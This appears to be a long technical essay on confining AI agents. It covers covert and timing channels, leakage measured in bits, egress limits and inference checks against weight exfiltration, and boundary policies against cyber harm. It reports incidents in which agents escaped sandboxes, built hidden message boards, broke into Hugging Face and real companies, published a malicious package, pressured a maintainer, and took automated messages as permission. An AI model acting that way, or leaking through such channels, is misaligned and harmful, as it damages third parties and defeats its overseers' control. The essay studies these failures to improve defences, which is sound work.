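*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers can reveal that a program does its job badly, but a leak will usually leave no sign.

Some of the leaks on his list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read, but others are less so. The program can create a temporary file and let the owner check whether it exists. It can vary the amount on the bill, which the owner has to see. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed. That last signal is noisy, but as long as the effect isn't zero, the sender can encode and repeat the message until it gets through.

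Lampson sorted these into three kinds of channel, and an agent has all of them:

| Channel | Lampson's example | Ann's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, which one program writes and another reads | a temporary file | a calendar entry that colleagues can see |
| Legitimate, meant for output | the bill | the wording of an email that Ann asked for |
| Covert, not meant for communication | the load on the machine | the moment at which the email leaves |

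Engineers now usually count storage channels as covert channels too. They contrast them with timing channels, which Shmatikov describes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as carrying information by when something happens.

Lampson's program and an agent differ mainly in their legitimate channels. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill could leak a few bits, or tens of bits. An agent writes free text, and there are many equally good ways to write a polite email. The model's choice among them can carry information even if no sentence mentions the secret, and so can its choice of which tool to call first.

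Lampson's simplest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He called this "quite impractical", since even reading a disk affects the rest of the machine. A looser rule allows calls to programs that are trusted or also confined. An agent that starts other agents or uses installed tools needs the same rule, or it could get an unconfined helper to send the message. For the remaining channels, he proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into them. For example, if the customer can work out the bill in advance from a published price, the program can't encode anything in it. Ann could do the same by letting her assistant send only a form letter at a fixed hour.

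Enforcing that rule on system load may mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson as concluding that engineers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry an unreasonable penalty. One idea was to show each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, but users can also judge time from outside the system. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

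### Measuring a leak in bits

Bounding a channel requires a unit. Quantitative information flow, which *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1982 and Gray in 1991, measures how much someone learns about a secret by watching a program run. Let *S* be the secret and *X* everything the observer sees. The observer's uncertainty before the run is the entropy

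*H*(*S*) = −Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the observer gives to the value *s*. Write *H*(*S* | *X*) for the average uncertainty that remains after the run. The leakage is the difference, a formula that *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies to conversations with language models:

leakage = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *X*).

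Suppose the outsider knows only that the contract price is a whole number of millions from 1 to 8, all equally likely. His uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. If he learns whether the price is above 4 million, four possibilities remain and his uncertainty falls to 2 bits, so the answer leaked 1 bit. Noninterference requires the leakage to be zero.

The formula gives an average, and a particular answer can leak much more. Answering whether the price is above 7 million leaks only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, which rules out very little. But one time in eight the answer is yes, and the outsider learns the exact price.

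A limit on leakage doesn't require knowing what the model is trying to say. Leakage is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *S*). If the channel has *n* outputs that the observer can tell apart, then

*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *X*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*X*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

One use of the channel therefore leaks at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and *k* uses leak at most *k* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. This bound holds for any code the sender and receiver might have agreed on, so it is a much stronger guarantee than a filter that looks for suspicious text can give.

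The limit holds only if *n* counts every outcome the observer can distinguish. A yes-or-no answer by itself carries at most one bit, but if the model also chooses the minute within an hour at which the answer arrives, there are 120 possible outcomes and the limit rises to 6.9 bits. Sending answers at fixed times brings the limit back to one bit.

An attacker can make up for a narrow channel by using it more often. In tests on seven widely used language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the number of bits each reply leaked.

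*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) sets such a limit as an information budget. Its system keeps a user's private documents away from a cloud model, which receives only the finished answer, and a ledger records how much each answer might disclose. The median answer used 10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a cap of 16 nats, or about 23 bits, kept most of the benefit in question answering. The paper concedes that this cap is too loose to protect a short secret. Twenty-three bits can identify one possibility among more than 8 million, which is more than enough to reveal a six-digit code.

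### What a daily limit stops

Counting bytes is much easier than counting bits of leakage, and a byte count can only overstate the leak through the traffic it covers. Suppose a company lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave the machines on which an agent runs. That is about 11,600 bytes a second. The time that a theft takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate:

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
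|---|---|---|
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days |
| A customer database | 10 gigabytes | 10 days |
| Two pages of instructions | about 6,000 bytes | half a second |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 3 thousandths of a second |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. At this rate, stealing the weights would take almost three years. Somebody would have a good chance of noticing in that time, and the model might be out of date before the last part arrived. The limit protects the customer database only if someone examines the traffic within ten days.

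The limit doesn't protect the key, and lowering it doesn't help, because even a hundred-word email has about 600 bytes, enough for 18 such 256-bit keys. If the text has to read like an ordinary email, it might carry only about one bit per letter, but one key would still fit. A well-equipped attacker who gets only 200 of the 256 bits can find the other 56 by trying every combination.

Replacing free text with yes-or-no answers only slows the theft, though a policy might endorse them because each holds at most one bit. If each answer reveals a different bit of the 256-bit key, 256 answers reveal all of it, which takes less than 11 days at one answer an hour. To protect the key by limiting outflow alone, a company would have to keep everything the agent sends during the key's lifetime well below 256 bits, which would leave the agent hardly able to do any work.

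Outflow limits can prevent the theft of large amounts of data, if someone is watching, but not of small secrets, and a thief can do a lot of damage with a small secret such as a key. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents used credentials that other organisations had left exposed, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Keeping a key out of the agent's reach protects it better than limiting outflow. A tool can hold the key and use it on the agent's behalf, so the agent can misuse the tool but can't send the key out. Replacing keys often also helps, because a key that leaks slowly will no longer work by the time all of it is out.

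A short dangerous recipe is harder still to contain. The model may have learned it in training, so there may be no file to lock away, and the recipe fits in any channel wide enough to be useful. Developers judge the content instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers, which are language models that read what goes in and out and block a narrow class of information about weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company says that no classifier is perfect, and that it doesn't aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

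### Compression, copies and busy servers

A thousand days is the time needed to steal the full terabyte. If a usable copy of the weights fits into a quarter of the space, the theft takes 250 days. The time therefore depends on the size of the smallest version worth stealing, which the defender has to guess.

The limit also has to apply to the total data that leaves, not to each agent or server separately. A thousand copies with an allowance of one gigabyte a day each could together send out a terabyte in a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. Small secrets require almost no allowance, since 256 copies could leak a 256-bit key if each revealed one bit through a single yes or no. The copies would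 have to agree on who sends which bit, but copies of one model may be able to do this without communicating, and supposedly isolated agents did exchange messages in a 2026 incident at OpenAI.

Exfiltration is hardest to limit when a company sells the model's output, because the servers that hold the weights must also send replies to customers, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. At a terabyte a day, an attacker who controls the servers could hide the weights in ordinary-looking replies and extract them all in about a day. Limiting traffic to one gigabyte a day would slow the theft, but it would also put the company out of business.

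Rinberg and colleagues instead propose limiting how much data a model can hide in its replies. A model chooses words at random using a seed, a starting number that makes the choices repeatable. The company logs each request with its reply and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample of them. If a reply wasn't tampered with, the rerun should produce the same tokens. In practice a few tokens differ, because processors add numbers in varying order and round them differently, so the server estimates how likely each token is under this rounding noise and flags the unlikely ones.

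The guarantee is again a matter of counting. Suppose a reply has ℓ tokens and the checker tolerates at most τ bits of surprise per token on average. At most 2<sup>ℓτ</sup> replies can then pass, so an attacker who wants to convey *n* random bits in a checked reply succeeds with probability at most

2<sup>ℓτ</sup> / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

Once *n* is more than slightly larger than ℓτ, the attacker has almost no chance. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity available for hidden data. That slows the theft at least 200-fold, from about one day to more than 200 days.

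The method assumes that the checking server and the logs are sound, that the attacker cannot predict which replies the company will check, that there are no side channels such as timing, and that the weights cannot be compressed. It is designed to detect a tampered server. If the model gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, the rerun would produce the same reply, so the method offers no defence.

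An attacker can leak data slowly enough to stay within the normal variation of honest replies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence over many replies while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. Their test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the seed. Within the 250 replies of each test, it missed some attackers who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. They conclude that such rates may be too slow for stealing weights but are fast enough to leak small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key takes about 8,500, which is a few long replies.

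### What Anthropic has published about its limits

Anthropic announced outflow limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its report describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. As in the table above, the weights are so large that limiting the rate of outflow makes them slow to steal, and security staff can detect and block unusual traffic.

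Anthropic expected to eventually lower its limits on outbound data enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems. Its description of the controls doesn't include a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Setting up the controls had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped with detection. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

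Other measures from the same report limit who can read the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. These safeguards are meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and attackers backed by the full effort of a state, who are the most likely to have the patience for a slow leak.

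By August 2026 the policy had moved closer to denial by default. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it, and that fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems with weights or customer data. Besides the theft of weights, the company now also counts its own models breaking out of its systems as a possible threat. For tests of models' hacking abilities, it asks outside evaluators to allow a connection only to the service that runs the model, and to keep that service's access keys outside the test environment.

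The same post shows how a confinement policy can fail without anyone defeating it. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, an outside evaluator's environment was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation, partly by having the model try to escape under close supervision.

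## Cyber attacks: what a boundary policy forbids and what it misses

Limits on outflow protect data that a company already holds. In a cyber attack, an agent harms computers that belong to someone else, and the agent's operator neither writes nor sees the rules on those computers. One remedy would be to make the victim's computers impossible to break into. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI systems and the hardware they run on should carry machine-checked proofs that they meet specifications chosen by people. They suggest solving easier problems with clear specifications before attempting one like "don't drive humanity extinct". Computer security is first on their list, because they think it "quite easy to write" a formal specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

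They make this claim only about the specification. They think the really hard steps are writing code that meets it and proving that it does. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computers during tests of their hacking abilities. The organisations that ran the tests published accounts that let us check which of the agents' acts the credential rule would have forbidden.

### The credential rule

For a machine *m*, the rule might read

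access(*p*, *r*, *m*) ⇒ ∃*c*. presented(*p*, *c*, *m*) ∧ valid(*c*, *r*, *m*).

A party *p* may obtain the right *r* on *m* only after presenting a credential *c* that *m* accepts for that right. This rule must hold at every step of every run. It is a safety property in Schneider's sense because a break-in happens at a definite moment.

The formula includes *r* because there are many kinds of access. A public web server responds to strangers without identifying them, so the policy's author has to list what a stranger may do. An account holder may upload files, but that shouldn't let them run commands on the server that stores the files. The one-line rule therefore needs an access matrix for every machine. Writing these matrices is routine, but each one has to be correct.

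The rule also belongs to the machine under attack, so an agent's operator can enforce only a boundary policy. This policy lists the systems the agent may reach and the tools and credentials it may use there.

### A shared package service at OpenAI

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in many of these tests the company intended agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. Some agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could fetch packages from the internet.

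In May 2026, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the service, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. The policy itself was at fault, because it let agents write to a store that other agents could read. Under Denning's relation, this means data may flow between them. Because the agents shared credentials, the service also couldn't distinguish between them, so it couldn't have enforced a rule about individual agents.

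Later that month, agents got onto the internet by making the package service send requests for them. The service was a confused deputy, since it had a right to connect that the agents lacked. This time the policy was sound, but a flaw in the service let the agents get around it. In June, another flaw led the service to issue administrator credentials to agents that held only ordinary ones, and it then accepted those credentials as valid.

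OpenAI took the service offline in early July, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted which requests agents could make. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, which stored messages in directory names. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned board between July 7 and July 13.

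Agents also reached the internet again and looked for solutions to their test tasks. One found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly available online, checked that they worked and shared them on the board. Using these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents ran programs on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Logging in with the leaked credentials complied with the credential rule, since Hugging Face's systems accepted them. But running programs on the workers violated it, because no account had permission to do that. If Hugging Face's software had provably met the rule, the agents could have done only what the owners of those 14 accounts could do. That would have prevented most of the damage, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. However, the accounts had write permission, so the agents could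 still have changed their owners' files.

At least one agent noticed the difference between a working credential and permission. It described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against its goal. Another agent held back until a message on the board told it to go ahead within six minutes, and it treated the message as authorization. A monitor that accepts approvals only from a person, through a channel that agents can't write to, would not have counted that message as approval.

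### An open network at Anthropic's evaluator

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Claude models did after an evaluator's configuration mistake let them reach the internet without having to break out of anything. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look.

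In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found fictional instructions for staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials the package sent back to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

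Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar severity beyond a fourth it had already identified. In that case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The intended policy would have prevented all four incidents, but nobody had implemented it. The statement in the prompt misdescribed the network and did nothing to restrict it. A firewall that allowed connections only to the exercise's own machines would have stopped every attack, whatever the models believed about their environment.

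This advantage is important because the models' accounts of their surroundings turned out to be unreliable. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading. It now describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

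The credential rule would have covered little of this. The models got in partly through weak passwords, and a correctly guessed password is a valid credential. They also used services that required no password. On a literal reading, entering such a service violates the rule, but the owner had configured it to let everyone in. Opening an account on PyPI and publishing a package is the registry's intended use, and the victims' own machines installed the package. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by its July report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

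### Internet access given on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, though no agent escaped and no network was misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

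In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Separate sandboxes couldn't prevent this sharing because the agents could pass information through the internet.

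The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds but, according to OpenAI's own account of the case, it didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the open internet. The policy therefore had a gap where the harm occurred. The credential rule has the same gap, because anyone may open an account on a code-sharing site, propose a change and write to a maintainer. GitHub, the site in this case, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service, but those terms are written in English, and GitHub's software can't check them on every request.

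| Act | What failed | Does the credential rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes for each other in OpenAI's package service | the policy, which gave all of them one shared store | no, OpenAI had issued the credentials |
| Agents use the package service to reach the internet | enforcement, through a flaw in the service | no, the service used its own right to connect |
| Agents log in to Hugging Face with leaked credentials | OpenAI's containment, earlier on | no, the credentials were valid |
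| Agents run programs on Hugging Face's workers | enforcement at Hugging Face | yes |
| A Claude model enters a company through a weak password | configuration of the test network | no, the password was correct |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | configuration of the test network | no, anyone may publish |
| An agent presses a maintainer to accept malicious code | the policy, which left the internet open | no, anyone may propose a change |

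### How often models leave their scope

After its incident, AISI built a simulation to measure this behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes hacking challenges with a stated target. The researchers counted how often a model targeted anyone else, such as the maintainers of open-source software. An automated pipeline wrote the scenarios, and no real systems were involved.

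OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and used the 10 scenarios that had most often drawn out-of-scope behaviour from GPT-6. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use, and the choice of scenarios may exaggerate the gap between the models. Astra may also have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation.

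OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The two findings may both be right, since OpenAI used its own tests and AISI focused on the scenarios that went worst. Neither is much evidence of how the model would behave under a new kind of pressure.

Even when AISI rewrote the prompt to limit the task explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. A list of targets in a prompt only influences the model, whereas a firewall would use the same list to allow or block each connection. Astra also often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked.

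AISI's November follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models tested sometimes took such actions in simulation, Mythos 5 most often. When models held back, some cited harm or scope as the reason, and others cited practical obstacles. A model that holds back for practical reasons may go ahead once it is better at hacking.

### Valid credentials and authorized use

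A credential is valid if the machine accepts it, and its use is authorized if the owner of the account or system has agreed to it. The machine can check validity from its own records. Whether a use is authorized depends on how the party using the credential got it and on what the owner wanted, and the machine usually has no record of either.

As evidence of poor security in critical infrastructure, Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A launch system with that code could be proven to satisfy a specification that requires a valid code and still let in anyone who tried eight zeros.

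Better credentials narrow the gap. A physical security key, for example, is much harder to leak than a string of characters, because a thief needs the device. If Hugging Face accounts had required one for every change, the 14 leaked strings would have been useless by themselves. But automated programs often can't press a button on a key, which is one reason companies issue strings. A key also doesn't help when an agent already working on its user's machine with her permission obeys an outsider's message, as Ann's assistant does, because the credentials and the device are both valid.

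A stricter rule on the agent's side would let it log in only with credentials its operator had issued to it. Taint tracking can enforce this kind of rule about where data came from, and the rule would have blocked the leaked credentials without anyone having to work out whose they were. But it has to cover every way of logging in. An agent that writes its own programs can put a credential into an ordinary web request, and a monitor that can't recognise it there won't apply the rule.

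### The victim's rules

When an agent proposes a connection, its monitor has an address, some data and perhaps a credential, but not the policy of whoever owns the machine at that address. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the network led there. A monitor that matched names would have made the same mistake. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so information about the owner's wishes helps when it is supplied.

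The operator can avoid the problem by listing the systems whose owners have consented. Professional penetration testers work under contracts that name the systems they may attack. A capability could encode the same permission as a token that names one target and expires with the contract. This is close to ideal for a security test because the list is short and the owners are known.

A general assistant can't work from such a list, because it may need any page on the web. Its operator could let it read public pages but not log in or submit anything. That rule would have stopped the malicious package and the fake identities, but not every intrusion. The internal Claude model got credentials just by reading a debugging page that a company had left exposed. Reading a page can be research or the start of a break-in, depending on what the agent does with the contents, perhaps many steps later.

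### Harm made of permitted steps

OpenAI warns that groups of agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. For example, agents had permission to install software through the package service, and the service had permission to fetch it from the internet. Each permission had a sensible purpose, but together they gave the agents a route out.

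Information-flow rules can detect some of these combinations because the flow relation is transitive. An administrator who drew every permitted flow in the test network would have found a path from each agent to every other agent through the package service. Finding the path to the internet would have required treating the service as a program that might do anything its rights allowed, which is a more pessimistic assumption than most administrators make about software they have bought. The fix is to let agents read packages but not write anything another agent can read. That would remove the message board, though covert channels could remain.

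Other combinations of actions can't be drawn as a path. In the malicious package case, the model opened an email account, registered with PyPI and uploaded a file. Strangers' computers then installed it, as they install thousands of other packages. A history rule could forbid that sequence, but nobody had thought to write one, and an agent looking for a way around the rules can try many sequences. A rule against publishing anything is easier to get right, as long as the agent's job doesn't include publishing software.

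### Help for verified users

A boundary policy also does little when a user who is authorized to use the tools intends harm. A company can test its server for vulnerabilities with the same program an attacker could use to break in. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no malicious user can make a system do what it provably cannot do, but this protects only against harms that someone can specify. No property of the program distinguishes the company's use from the attacker's.

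Developers therefore consider who is asking. Under a verified-access scheme, ordinary users get little help with attacks, and users who have shown that they work in defence get more. This resembles an access matrix whose rows are classes of users and whose columns are kinds of help. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A model judges which requests fall into that range, so the boundary is less exact than a matrix suggests.

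Verification keeps the strongest help from anonymous strangers without denying it to defenders, and it leaves a record of who asked. But a verified account can be stolen, and its credentials will still be valid. A verified security consultant may also have a dishonest client, or may turn his tools on a former employer. A developer could reduce these risks by tying permission to a system as well as a person. The user would have to prove control of the target, much as companies that certify websites ask an applicant to place a file on the server.

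Even perfect user verification wouldn't have prevented the AISI incident. AISI is about as well verified as a user can be, and the AI developers had let it switch off their filters because they trusted it. The models took the harmful actions, and AISI's staff intended no harm. A scheme that grants abilities to a trusted user also grants them to any agent working for that user, so it also needs a boundary policy around the agent.

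### Can proofs carry the weight?

Tegmark and Omohundro hope more broadly that mathematical proof can hold back any AI system, however intelligent, because no system can do what is provably impossible. Sceptics reply that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so the hard part becomes describing the world and the threat accurately enough in symbols. One of their examples is the software that helped land a rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that it wouldn't fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. On one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Makers of self-driving cars also verify some components, but they don't prove that the car won't crash.

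Much of the sceptics' case concerns biology, where proving a DNA sequence harmless seems to require simulating a human body. Defenders answer that the proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

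Computers are easier to prove things about than bodies, because engineers build them to follow exact rules. Tegmark and Omohundro also say it is often better to create a program and its proof together, and they expect that the verified programs in powerful systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They propose replacing complicated software with systems that are simple to model, rather than verifying today's software as it stands. Murray and colleagues did a little of this when they rewrote seL4's specification so that they could prove secrecy. A package service that only hands out approved files would be a reasonable candidate for the same approach.

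Redesigning software helps much less with the human parts of the incidents. Somebody posted credentials in public, somebody chose a weak password, and a maintainer had to decide whether to trust a stranger's code. Redesigned software could reject weak passwords, but no proof about the project's software would cover the maintainer's judgement.

An attack can also go beyond what the threat model covers. AISI built a simulated company network with several layers of protection and no planted way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 per run for the newer model, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A router configuration mistake let the models make their connections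 appear to come from inside the network. The result shows that a design can pass expert review while the network's actual configuration differs from it. It doesn't show that the models could take over a well-defended company's network, because the simulated one had no staff responding to attacks and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection.

A more modest defence of proofs is that they are one layer among several. OpenAI's lesson from July is that each security objective needs overlapping, independent controls, and that companies should keep attacking their own systems to check that the guarantees still hold. Proofs are useful alongside monitors that read a model's reasoning because the two fail for different reasons. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitors, which weren't running on the tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging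 Face. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A firewall doesn't read the reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect what it blocks.

This looks like the right place for them. A proof of the credential rule would be worth a lot of engineering effort because it would remove a class of flaws that caused much of the damage at Hugging Face, but it would have changed almost nothing in AISI's incident.

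### Where these policies sit on the scale

Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The credential rule for one machine belongs near level 3, like a rule about tool calls. So do a list of permitted destinations and a rule that agents may use only credentials issued to them. Engineers can check all of these with a model of the relevant machine or network.

A rule of "no unauthorized access to anyone's computer" is higher on the scale than the boundary policy, though it sounds like the same rule applied more widely. It depends on the wishes of every owner, so the verifier would need a world model that includes who owns what and what they have agreed to. "No cyber harm" is higher still, because it also covers a vulnerability report that a criminal reads, or a patch that breaks a hospital's software. Nobody has a world model that could settle such cases, so in practice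 an operator enforces the boundary policy and accepts that it misses some harms.

The table below applies a boundary policy of this lower kind to five cyber harms and the four sources of harm. It assumes that the operator writes the policy, that the agent can reach only listed destinations and log in only with issued credentials, and that a person approves anything it publishes. "Decisive" means that the policy prevents the harm whenever its enforcement works. Enforcement is least certain to work against a model with its own goals, which may search for flaws in it, as OpenAI's agents did while trying to pass a test. "Partial" means that the policy blocks some routes, and "silent" means that the harm uses only actions the policy allows. Approval counts as partial because an agent can mislead the person approving, and it gives no protection when that person is the user who wants the harm. If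 the agent writes out an attack program as text, a label can at least warn the user that an outsider may have influenced the program.

| Cyber harm | Planted text | Model's mistake | Model's own goals | User who wants the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a system that isn't a listed destination | decisive | decisive | decisive | decisive, unless the user can edit the list |
| Takeover of the operator's own machines, beyond the rights granted | decisive | decisive | decisive | decisive, unless the user administers them |
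| Login at a listed site with a leaked but valid credential | partial | partial | partial | silent |
| Malicious code or messages sent through a site open to everyone | partial | partial | partial | silent |
| Attack program written as text, for someone to run elsewhere | partial | silent | silent | silent |
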